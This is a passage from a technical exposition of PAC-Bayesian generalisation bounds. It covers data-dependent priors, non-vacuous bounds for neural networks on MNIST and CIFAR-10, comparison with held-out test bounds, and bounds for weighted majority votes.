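The simplest way to learn a prior from data is to split the sample. The learner trains the prior on m examples and computes the bound on the other n − m. Once the m examples are fixed, so is the prior, and the remaining examples are independent of it, so the averages over the prior and over those examples can be exchanged. The posterior may still depend on all n examples, because the change-of-measure inequality holds for every ρ. But the bound now uses the empirical risk on only the remaining examples, and the divergence and confidence terms are divided by n − m instead of n.

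In the running example, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.01, a training error of 0.2 and a divergence of 10 nats, Catoni's bound was 0.274. If the learner uses half the sample to choose the prior and this reduces the divergence to 1 nat, the bound on the other 500 examples is 0.264. The two bounds are equal if the split reduces the divergence to 2.7 nats, and if the divergence stays above that, the split gives a looser bound.

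Another method is to list candidate priors in advance and use the data to choose one. Each candidate is independent of the sample, so the exchange of averages holds for each, and a union bound divides δ among them. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that a single mixture prior gives the same kind of result. If the mixture gives weight pᵢ to candidate πᵢ, the divergence from the mixture is at most KL(ρ,πᵢ) + ln(1/pᵢ). The method works well for one or two adjustable numbers, such as the variance of a Gaussian prior, but not for the millions of numbers that specify its centre.

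The third method uses the whole sample for both purposes but limits how much the prior can reveal about any one example. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). A prior chosen this way is nearly independent of the sample. The set of unlucky samples can therefore be only moderately more probable than it would be for an independent prior, and the proof compensates by starting from a smaller δ. As *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) gives the result, with probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ,

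kl(ρ(r),ρ(R)) ≤ [KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n) + 2 max{ln(3/δ), nε²}]/n.

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 12 nats at ε = 0.01 but 1,200 nats at ε = 0.1. The theorem comes from *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy.

### From kernel methods to neural networks

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed learning the prior from data in 2006, and found that it gave much tighter bounds than generic priors. They wanted to approximate the best data-independent prior, and their bound included a penalty for the approximation error. They returned to the idea with Shiliang Sun in 2012. Much of the early success of PAC-Bayesian bounds was with kernel methods. In these methods, relatively few parameters describe the prior and posterior, as García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025)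 point out in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*.

Useful bounds were harder to compute for neural networks. Langford and Caruana computed some in 2001, but only for networks with two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

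Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then replaced each trained network with a Gaussian distribution over weights, and used gradient descent to adjust its centre and the variance of each weight to minimise a PAC-Bayesian bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, so the divergence depended on how far training had moved the weights rather than on their distance from zero. Only the prior's variance depended on the data. It was chosen from the grid of values 0.1·exp(−j/100), and the jth value received a share of the failure probability δ proportional to 1/j². Choosing a variance of e⁻⁶, where the optimisation began, adds about 12 nats to the divergence term in the bound.

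The tightest bound was 0.161, for a network with 471,000 parameters. Its randomised version had a test error of 0.034 and a divergence of 5,144 nats from the prior, so the 12 nats for the grid added little. With no divergence, the bound would have been about 0.033, so nearly all the looseness came from the divergence. The largest network had 2.4 million parameters and a bound of 0.223. As a check, Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, which had a divergence of 201,131 nats and, as expected, a vacuous bound.

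Private priors gave modestly tighter bounds than the closed-form bound of Lever and colleagues from the previous section. With the ten digits as separate classes, one version had a test error of 0.12 and a bound of 0.21, compared with 0.26 for the closed-form bound. At a lower temperature the test error fell to 0.06, but the bound rose to 0.65 and the closed-form bound to 1.00. The privacy argument had a gap, because the Langevin method that produced the prior is private only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

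Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, went back to plain sample splitting. They trained a network on half of MNIST's 60,000 training images, centred a Gaussian prior on its weights, trained the posterior on all 60,000 images and computed the bound on the half that the prior had not used. For a small convolutional network, the bound fell from 0.217 with a randomly centred prior to 0.0155 with a learned one. The test error fell from 0.051 to 0.010, and the divergence per example from 0.10 nats to about 0.0001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained networks with up to 15 layers and 13 million parameters and got bounds as low as 0.167.

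The table compares these results with those of Dziugaite and colleagues, who also split the sample. "Test error" is that of the randomised classifier.

| Source | Task and network | Data used for the prior | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes, fully connected | Variance only | 0.161 | 0.034 |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | 70% | 0.031 | 0.022 |
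| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0155 | 0.010 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.167 | 0.148 |

Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce a 2019 result that appeared to show learned priors were unnecessary. The result, from a preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári, was a bound of 0.023 on MNIST with a prior centred on random weights. Dziugaite and colleagues got 0.303 for the same architecture. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the preprint, report 0.316.

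These figures are historical, and more recent papers have mostly tried to do without learned priors. García-Pérez and colleagues describe their 2025 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which can be true only for priors that use no data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) replaces distributions over weights with distributions over data, and gives bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks with test errors of 0.8% to 1.0%. It also states that bounds based on distributions over weights are vacuous for large networks even with split priors, because the divergence grows with the number of parameters. The CIFAR-10 results contradict this, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the divergence generally got smaller in deeper networks.

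### When the best prior has to use data

So far, data have served as a substitute for knowing the distribution, but using examples to choose the prior can help even someone who knows it. That person could calculate the average posterior ρ̄, the best prior that doesn't depend on the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues, who call ρ̄ the oracle prior, proved that it can give a worse bound than a prior that uses some of the sample.

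Let J be a set of m examples, chosen without looking at the sample. By the argument for ρ̄, the best prior that may depend on J is the average posterior given those m examples. Write I for the mutual information between the rule and the whole sample, and I_J for the information the rule carries about the other n − m examples once those in J are known. These are the expected divergences from the two priors. Dziugaite and colleagues compare the priors using a linear bound,

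ρ(R) ≤ ( ρ(r) + [KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ)]/(an) ) / (1 − a/2),

where a = λ/n is fixed in advance between 0 and 2. With the data-dependent prior, n − m replaces n, and r covers only the examples outside J. Subtracting one expected bound from the other shows that the data-dependent prior is better exactly when

I/n − I_J/(n−m) > a·B + ln(1/δ)·[1/(n−m) − 1/n].

The left-hand side is the reduction in information per example. B is the amount by which the expected training error outside J exceeds that on the whole sample, and the last term is the increase from dividing ln(1/δ) by a smaller number of examples.

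The condition can't hold if J is chosen at random and the form of the prior is unrestricted. In that case B is zero, so the left-hand side would have to be positive. Since the examples are independent, conditioning on more of the others never reduces the information that the rule carries about one more example. On average, the rule therefore carries at least as much information per example about the remainder as about the whole sample, and the left-hand side is at most zero. A data-dependent prior can beat the oracle only if the examples in J have an unusually strong influence on the learned rule.

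A prior learned from part of the data can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior when a learner processes examples in order and takes smaller and smaller steps. Dziugaite and colleagues consider a linear classifier with 100 training examples, in which a few inputs carry the signal and very many carry only noise. The learner adds the t-th example to the weights with a step size of 1/t, so the noise from the first few examples has a large effect on the final weights, and a prior fixed in advance cannot account for it. In one such case, the expected bound is above 1 with the oracle prior but about 0.15 with a prior that uses the first 24 examples. Those 24 examples account for 98% of the sum of the squared step sizes, and hence for nearly all the noise that the examples add to the weights.

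The result proves only that splitting the data can help, for a linear bound and an artificial learner. A user can't calculate either of the two priors it compares. In practice, the stronger reason to learn a prior from data is usually that the distribution is unknown.

### How much data should the prior get?

To test whether real networks behave like the artificial learner, Dziugaite and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to train networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They began training the prior's centre and the final network on the same examples in the same order. They then divided the squared distance between the two sets of weights by the number of examples left for the bound. For Gaussians of fixed width, this ratio determines the divergence term.

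Training the prior's centre on fresh "ghost" data, which neither the final network nor the bound used, imitated the oracle prior. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the best share of the sample to give the prior was above 20%. For the convolutional network LeNet-5, it was between zero and 10%. When the prior had 40% of the sample, ghost data no longer brought its centre closer to the final weights. This suggests that much of the variability in SGD arises early in training.

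The best MNIST bound was about 11%, with the posterior centred on the weights SGD learned from the full sample. The best published bound for such networks had been 46%. The bound got looser when SGD continued to a lower training error, probably because the later steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

The best share of the data to give the prior was much larger when Dziugaite and colleagues trained the posterior to minimise the bound instead. Both the bound and the test error kept falling until the prior had around 90% of the sample. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network trained this way had an error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23, compared with an error of about 0.16 from ordinary training. Giving the prior 90% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 5,000 for the bound, which is much like an ordinary split into training and test sets.

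### Is it just a test set?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues tested this suspicion by comparing 14 published PAC-Bayesian bounds with the bounds a user could have had by stopping after learning the prior. For the latter, they evaluated the network at the prior's centre, using the examples reserved for the PAC-Bayesian bound as an ordinary test set. The test-set bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. Five of the cases are below, all at 96.5% confidence.

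| Task | Examples left for the bound | Test error of the prior's centre | Held-out test bound | PAC-Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.140 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.221 | 0.229 | 0.223 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 15,000 | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

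Electricity was the one exception. For CIFAR-10, Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed that 30,000 or 18,000 images were left for the bound, but the correct numbers, which the table uses, are 25,000 and 15,000. The correction raises the test bounds by at most about 0.001 and does not change which bound is tighter.

The comparison also assumes that the prior's centre would have the same error rate on the reserved examples as on the separate test set, which may slightly favour the held-out bound. The randomised convolutional network for MNIST had an error of 1.27% on the reserved images and 1.04% on the test set. Even at 1.27%, the held-out bound would be 0.0144, still below 0.0155.

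### Why the posterior stays put

The held-out bound is tighter because the posterior stays close to the prior. If both are Gaussians with standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence between them is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Moving the posterior's centre a distance of 0.1 from the prior's adds half a nat when σ = 0.1 and 50 nats when σ = 0.01.

With a wide prior, moving the posterior's centre away from the prior's adds little to the KL divergence, but random noise of that width in millions of weights can ruin a network's predictions. A posterior narrower than the prior would reduce the noise but increase the divergence. Halving the standard deviation of one weight adds 0.32 nats, so halving it for all 13 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network would add about 4 million nats, with only 15,000 examples left for the bound. For a tight bound, the prior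 must therefore be narrow and already centred on a good network, and the posterior must keep nearly the same centre and width.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw this in their experiments. For the convolutional MNIST network, the prior's centre and the posterior both had a test error of 1.04%. When they greatly reduced the weight of the divergence term during training, the posterior moved further from the prior and its test error fell to 1.01%, but the bound nearly doubled, from 0.0155 to 0.0296.

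CIFAR-10 left more room for improvement. With half the data used to learn the prior, one training objective reduced the nine-layer network's error from 25.2% to 23.1%, but its bound was 0.373. The objective with the tightest bound, 0.290, slightly increased the error to 25.4%. García-Pérez and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent data-dependent priors, now say that on tasks like CIFAR-10 the approach "becomes equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with added complexity, so they left learned priors out of their paper.

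### What defenders can reply

A PAC-Bayesian learner trains on all the data, whereas a held-out set can't contribute to training. This is a common defence of learning the prior from part of the data, but it helps only if the posterior learns something from the rest. When half the data was used for the prior in the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the prior's centre and the posterior with the tightest bound both had an error of 16.9%. Ordinary training on all the data gave 14.1%, so most of the benefit of the second half was lost. The defence is stronger for very small samples. In tests by Foong and colleagues with 30 examples, holding data back roughly doubled the true risk.

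Defenders can also point out that a PAC-Bayesian bound can serve as a training objective. Gradient descent can minimise it directly, which automatically limits how far the posterior moves. García-Pérez and colleagues derived a new objective for this purpose,

ρ(r) + K + √(2ρ(r)K), with K = [KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

At zero training error it equals K, which is half the value of the objective that gave Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues their best MNIST bounds. The bound can also replace a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that networks with lower bounds usually had lower test errors. A union bound over 42 million combinations of settings would add only 17.6 nats, or 0.0006 per example with 30,000 examples. But a held-out set with a similar union bound can also be used to choose between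 networks, so this use isn't special to PAC-Bayesian bounds.

Dziugaite and colleagues instead defend data-dependent priors as a way to help explain why SGD generalises. They accept that someone who just wants a tight certificate should use most of any extra data for training and hold out a small part. A held-out bound shows only that a network generalises, whereas a bound with a data-dependent prior can show that the final weights were largely predictable from an early part of the data. This stability could be part of an explanation.

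The 14 comparisons do not settle this point, because their posteriors were trained to stay close to the prior. In the experiments with the 11% bound, the posterior was centred on what SGD had learned from all the data, so the bound concerned the full training run. It was also much looser than a held-out bound would be for a comparable network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that even then the prior must already favour networks that generalise, and the bound does not explain why training on the first part of the data produces such networks.

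## How much weight the prior must give to good predictors

Any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. Picard-Weibel and colleagues worked out how good the prior has to be for a bound to reach a given value. For most PAC-Bayesian bounds, this depends only on how well rules drawn from the prior fit the sample.

### Only the training errors count

Their theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior ρ only through its average training error ρ(r) and a divergence of the form π[D(ρ/π)], where D is convex and a larger divergence never lowers the bound. Setting D(x) = x ln x gives the KL divergence, so the class includes the McAllester, Seeger–Maurer and Catoni bounds. For any bound in this class, by the theorem, the distribution of training error among rules drawn from the prior determines the lowest value that any posterior can reach.

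The proof evens out the posterior among rules that fit equally well. Suppose the prior is uniform over three rules, where A and B have a training error of 0.1 and C has 0.3. The posterior (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) has an average training error of 0.14 and a KL divergence of 0.297 nats. Sharing the weight of A and B equally gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which keeps the same average error but lowers the divergence to 0.044 nats. By Jensen's inequality, such averaging never raises a convex divergence. The best posterior can therefore treat all rules with the same training error alike, so the learner only has to choose how much to reweight each training error between 0 and 1. For linear bounds, the free-energy formula shows this directly, since Z = π[exp(−λr)] depends on the rules only through their training errors.

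The number of parameters no longer appears. This may explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found smaller divergences in deeper networks. Their priors came from training on part of the data, and the deeper networks had lower errors after that training. Moving weight towards still better networks then gained little, so the best trade-off had a smaller divergence. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to those experiments, because the posteriors had to be Gaussian.

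The true risk no longer appears in the bound either. If true and random labels gave the same distribution of training errors under the prior, the best guarantee would be the same for both. A valid guarantee is almost always useless for random labels, so it would be useless for the true labels too. A good guarantee on real data therefore requires a prior whose rules fit the true labels better than random ones.

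In a second theorem, Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that if prior A puts at least as much weight as prior B on rules with training error at most s, for every level s, then A's best guarantee is at least as good as B's. They pair draws from the two priors so that the draw from A never has the higher training error, then use the pairing to turn any posterior for B into one for A. The new posterior has no higher average training error than the original, and it diverges no more from A than the original does from B.

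The conclusion doesn't apply to bounds without the required form, such as Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin's Bernstein-type bound (2013), which also uses the variance of the losses, and a 2023 bound by Kyoungseok Jang and colleagues, which is based on a betting argument. Catoni's localised bounds contain the extra term ln π[exp(−βr)], but the conclusion still applies to them because this term depends on the same distribution of training errors. It doesn't apply to his relative bounds, because they depend on how often two rules differ in their errors on the sample.

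### The weight a guarantee requires

Suppose we want a guarantee of G from the Hoeffding version of Catoni's bound. Let m be the prior weight of the rules with training error below some level s. By the second theorem, the most favourable case is that these rules make no errors at all and the others have a training error of exactly s. Then Z = m + (1−m)exp(−λs), and the bound can reach G only if

m + (1−m)exp(−λs) ≥ (1/δ) exp(−λG + λ²/(8n)).

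The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ. For s close to G, the term exp(−λs) is much smaller than this, so m has to be at least about

exp(−2nG²)/δ.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a slightly weaker statement that holds for every λ. For any α between 0 and 1, the prior must put weight of at least α·exp(−2nG²)/δ on rules with a training error of at most G/(1−α). If G is below √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), no prior suffices, even one that puts all its weight on a perfect rule.

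Their example uses a dataset the size of MNIST (60,000 data points in ten classes), with δ = 0.035 and a target of 1.5%. Here 2nG² = 27, and exp(−27)/0.035 is about 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹. With α = 0.1, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹² to rules with a training error of at most 1.67%. (They give 5.3 × 10⁻¹² and 1.65%.) Their numerical calculation is stricter, requiring a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for rules with an error below 1%.

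Small as these weights are, a prior that contains no information about images falls far short of them. If a rule labels every image at random, its chance of getting fewer than 1.65% wrong is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If instead every rule in the prior sorts the images perfectly by digit but assigns the ten digit names in random order, one order in 10! is right. This gives a weight of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough for the target. A prior could also sort the images perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and label each cluster at random. One wrong label would mean an error of 5%, so all 20 must be right. The chance of that is 10⁻²⁰ (Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰), which is far too small.

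The cluster example looks much less damning with a sharper bound. On the same data, the Hoeffding version gives the 20-cluster prior a guarantee of 2.0%, which narrowly misses the target. Catoni's Φ version, with a large λ fixed in advance, gives 0.08%. Even with 400 perfect clusters, where the correct labelling has a prior weight of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, the Φ version gives 1.53%.

The table shows the weight needed for a 1.5% guarantee if all the good rules have the same training error and the other rules are too poor to matter.

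| Training error of the good rules | Hoeffding version | Catoni's Φ version, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻³⁹³ |
| 0.5% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁸ |
| 1% | impossible | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |

For rules that make no training errors, the Φ version requires a weight of (1−G)ⁿ/δ, or roughly exp(−nG)/δ. The Hoeffding version has G² in the exponent because it assumes the largest possible variance, even for rules that almost never err. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would have looser requirements, but do not derive them.

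Even the looser requirement is hard to meet in practice. As a code length, a weight of 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ is about 34 bits, and a weight of 4 × 10⁻³⁹³ is about 1,300 bits, or 163 bytes. With a file-length prior, a network that makes no errors on 60,000 images would therefore have to fit in a file of about 163 bytes.

### Does the bound explain why networks generalise?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that the explanation for generalisation lies in the prior. If a good guarantee needs a prior that already favours rules suited to the data, then the prior is more than a device for computing a bound, and its origin needs explaining. They doubt that deep networks have a natural candidate. In the limit of infinite width, a fully connected network with suitably scaled random Gaussian weights becomes a Gaussian process, a standard kind of random function. As layers are added, its output stops depending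 on the input. Under such a prior, different images get the same output, so the bounds are loose or vacuous.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues think learned priors only move the question to the first stage of training. They credit the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022 mostly to the idea that compressible networks generalise, and little to PAC-Bayesian theory.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that PAC-Bayesian bounds, and the weighted union bound for countable lists, have long characterised the neural network behaviour that people find puzzling. His main idea is the "soft inductive bias". A learner can keep a huge set of rules, including complicated ones, and still avoid overfitting, as long as it prefers some of them to others that fit equally well.

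He illustrates this with polynomials. A penalty that grows with the power of each term lets a 15th-order polynomial fit a straight line when the data lie on one, and curve only as needed to fit them otherwise. In his tests on three regression problems, this model did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size. A 150th-order version could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave reasonable fits to structured data.

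Wilson also applies a test that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed after they showed that image networks can fit random labels. Under this test, a useful measure of generalisation must take different values for true and random labels. The VC dimension fails because it describes the whole set of rules, so it is the same in both cases. Dziugaite and Roy showed, using random labels, that PAC-Bayesian bounds pass.

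But the theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues shows that the best possible bound can differ between the two sets of labels only if the prior's training errors also differ. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether the difference in training errors is the explanation or itself needs explaining.

Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by SGD. This procedure amounts to sampling from a prior restricted to networks that fit, so the result suggests that most such networks predict well, at least on tasks where guessing works. Guessing is impractical where networks that fit are very rare. If their prior weight were 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹, finding one would take about 19 billion guesses on average.

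He also reports that larger networks tend to compress better after training, which would give them more weight under a file-length prior. He says the reason is an open question, and calls for more work on which properties of priors lead to tighter bounds.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reply that a soft preference guards against overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem. Suppose an unknown function takes and returns integers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and we observe that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit these observations, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second to the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A flat prior over either family gives the same penalty of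 ln 361 ≈ 5.9 nats, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the straight lines.

Relabelling the rules in the same way in the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so the bound on the gap between true and empirical risk stays the same, however strange the favoured rules become. Requiring the prior to favour simple rules doesn't help much, because any prior favours rules with short descriptions in some language. One can always design a code that gives the prior's favourites the shortest strings. Ebtekar and colleagues would favour rules that have short programs given all the information the learner already has. But the ideal version of this prior cannot be computed, and their guarantee covers only log loss.

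Like Picard-Weibel and colleagues, they are right about what the bounds leave out, but a bound with a data-independent prior is still informative. Because the user fixed the prior before seeing the sample, a tight bound reveals something about the data, and the same calculation fails to give a tight bound when the labels are random. A tight bound shows that having many parameters doesn't prevent generalisation when the prior suits the data. It doesn't show why predictors with short descriptions, or any other feature the prior favours, should have low error on photographs or text. Explaining that requires studying the data, the architecture and the training method.

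### A learnable problem where every prior fails

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that a successful learner may have no prior that gives a good bound, even when it is learning thresholds on a line. Thresholds are easy to learn. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any method that returns a threshold consistent with the sample to have, with 99% confidence, a true risk below 1/4.

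Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to N, and take any learner that turns n examples into a posterior ρ. For n > 1 and γ between 0 and 1, define

W = log⁽ⁿ⁾(N) / (10n/γ)³ⁿ,

where log⁽ⁿ⁾ means taking the logarithm n times in a row. The theorem says that there is a distribution of examples, with labels that some threshold gets exactly right, for which the following holds whatever the prior π. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either

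KL(ρ,π) is at least of order (γ²/n²) log(W/n), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors,

or

ρ(R) > 1/2 − γ − n/W.

For fixed n and γ, W grows without limit as N does. So if the inputs can be any natural number, then for every learner, every n and every K, there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/16, the divergence exceeds K or the true risk exceeds 1/4. This holds even when the prior depends on that distribution, so using Catoni's average posterior as the prior doesn't avoid the problem.

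In the earlier brightness example, where the posterior was uniform over all consistent thresholds, using the average posterior as the prior left a divergence of only 0.9 nats because the brightness was uniform. Suppose the brightness takes the values 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on down to 4⁻ᴷ, all equally likely, with the correct threshold halfway down the list. The consistent thresholds still lie between two neighbouring examples, but most of that interval is right next to the brighter one. The posterior therefore reveals where that example was, and for K much larger than n the expected divergence is about ln(K/n) nats even with the best prior. Spreading the posterior evenly over the logarithm of the brightness would fix this case, but a list whose logarithms grow exponentially would cause the same problem.

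The general proof uses Ramsey theory, which guarantees regular patterns in any large enough structure, to find a bad list for every learner. The pattern here is a large set of inputs on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples rather than their values. A learner that does well must switch from one label to the other somewhere, so its predictions jump noticeably at one of the examples. Moving that example moves the jump, and someone who draws enough rules from the posterior can find the jump by binary search. No single prior can give much weight to all the places where the jump might be, so the divergence is large for many of them.

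Picard-Weibel and colleagues fix the prior and look for the best posterior, whereas the argument here starts from the learner. For each of the bad distributions, a prior with all its weight on the correct threshold would allow a posterior with zero divergence from it. The learner can't produce that posterior because it doesn't know the distribution.

Livni and Moran point out that no single input distribution is bad for every learner. If the distribution is known, a short list of thresholds approximates all the others to within a small error, as in Catoni's nets. A learner that chooses from this list, with a flat prior over it, has a small divergence whatever N is. Their theorem also allows useful bounds on a finite range of inputs if n grows with log\* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to bring it to 1 or below, which is 5 for N = 2⁶⁴.

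So the result has almost no practical effect for ordinary computer data. If a camera stores brightness as a 64-bit number, W is below 1 for every n ≥ 2, and the theorem gives no information. The divergence between any single threshold and a flat prior over all 2⁶⁴ thresholds is 44 nats. With this prior, 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.01, Catoni's bound is 0.048. An appendix to Catoni's monograph also uses a flat prior when it shows how to compute his bounds for rules that compare several measurements with thresholds.

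The theorem matters more for the debate about what explains generalisation. Livni and Moran read it as showing that a learner can generalise without being biased towards any prior in the PAC-Bayesian sense. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest example, learns thresholds quickly on every distribution, including those where no prior gives it a useful bound. Failing to find a good bound is therefore no evidence that a learner will predict badly.

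According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, reviewers objected that the paper used a bound far from the tightest known and that one-dimensional problems have little practical interest. Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's tighter bound can also fail, and that the result covers any set of rules containing the one-dimensional thresholds, such as linear classifiers with many inputs. The first answer is convincing because the theorem concerns the KL divergence itself, so a different formula for combining it with the training error doesn't help.

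Changing what the prior may depend on does help. The priors in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, which may depend on 2n examples that include the sample, already kept the divergence finite for a single-threshold learner. For any set of rules with VC dimension d, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou construct a learner that minimises the training error and whose divergence from such a prior is at most d ln(2n). The resulting bounds hold with high probability as well as on average, and using them doesn't require collecting the n extra examples, because the limit d ln(2n) doesn't depend on what those examples are.

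## What the average voter's error says about a majority vote

Most of the guarantees so far bound ρ(R), the error rate of the Gibbs classifier, which draws a new rule for every picture. Someone who has trained a hundred rules will probably let them vote instead, and want to know how often the vote is wrong. How much a bound on ρ(R) helps depends on the loss.

### Averaging numbers and counting votes

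Suppose two equally weighted rules estimate the number of fish in a picture as 4 and 8, and the true number is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The averaged prediction is 6, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the variance of the two predictions, and for squared error the average loss exceeds the loss of the average by this variance. For any other convex loss, as for log loss earlier, a PAC-Bayesian bound on ρ(R) holds unchanged for the aggregated predictor by Jensen's inequality.

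Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to classification error. Call the rules voters, and let W be the posterior weight of the voters that mislabel a given picture. The Gibbs classifier errs on that picture with probability W. With two classes, the majority vote is right if W is below 1/2 and wrong otherwise, counting ties as errors. The vote's error therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at W = 1/2, which makes it a non-convex function of W, and the vote can do much better or somewhat worse than its average voter.

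The average of W over pictures is ρ(R), and the vote can err only where W is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality,

R(vote) ≤ P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2E[W] = 2ρ(R).

This is the factor-two bound, which is so old that John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor called it "the folk theorem" in 2002 (Wu, Masegosa and colleagues, 2021, *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*).

The factor of two can't be lowered in general. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of voters in which slightly under half are perfect and the rest all err on the same pictures. For instance, if 49 of 100 equally weighted voters never err and the other 51 all err on the same 10% of pictures, the average voter errs on 5.1% of pictures and the majority vote errs on 10%.

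At the other extreme, suppose 49% of the voters are wrong on every picture, though not always the same 49%. The vote never errs, but the factor-two bound is 0.98. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, use a case like this to show that the bound does not account for how individually poor voters can correct each other's errors. Even in the running example, doubling Catoni's bound of 0.274 on the Gibbs classifier gives a bound of 0.548 for the vote, which is higher than the expected error rate of guessing at random between two labels.

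### Two voters at a time

To take account of voters correcting each other, we need to know whether they err on the same pictures. Draw two voters independently from the posterior. Their joint error J is the probability that both mislabel a new picture, and their disagreement D is the probability that they give it different labels. (The same voter may come up twice, and then the two agree.)

On a given picture, both voters err with probability W², so J = E[W²]. The vote errs only where W ≥ 1/2, which is the same as W² ≥ 1/4, so Markov's inequality now gives

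R(vote) ≤ 4J.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues introduced this second-order bound in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), where they call J the tandem loss.

With two classes, voters who disagree can't both be wrong, so exactly one of them is. On a given picture this happens with probability 2W(1−W). Averaging over pictures gives D = 2ρ(R) − 2J, or

ρ(R) = J + D/2.

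The second-order bound therefore also equals 4ρ(R) − 2D. For the same average error, more disagreement lowers the bound. Disagreement doesn't involve the true labels, so a user can estimate it from unlabelled pictures.

### The C-bound

The mean and variance of W together give a tighter limit. The variance is V = J − ρ(R)². The Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality limits the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by at least a to V/(V + a²). If ρ(R) is below 1/2, W has to exceed its mean by at least 1/2 − ρ(R) for the vote to err. Hence

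R(vote) ≤ V / ( V + (1/2 − ρ(R))² ),

which for two classes equals

1 − (1 − 2ρ(R))² / (1 − 2D).

This is the C-bound, which Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues brought into PAC-Bayesian theory in 2006. Leo Breiman had used a similar bound in his 2001 paper on random forests.

Wu and colleagues found a form of the proof that shows how the C-bound and the second-order bound are related. Pick any number μ below 1/2. The parabola (W − μ)²/(1/2 − μ)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever W ≥ 1/2, so it always lies on or above the vote's 0–1 loss. Its average over pictures is therefore an upper bound:

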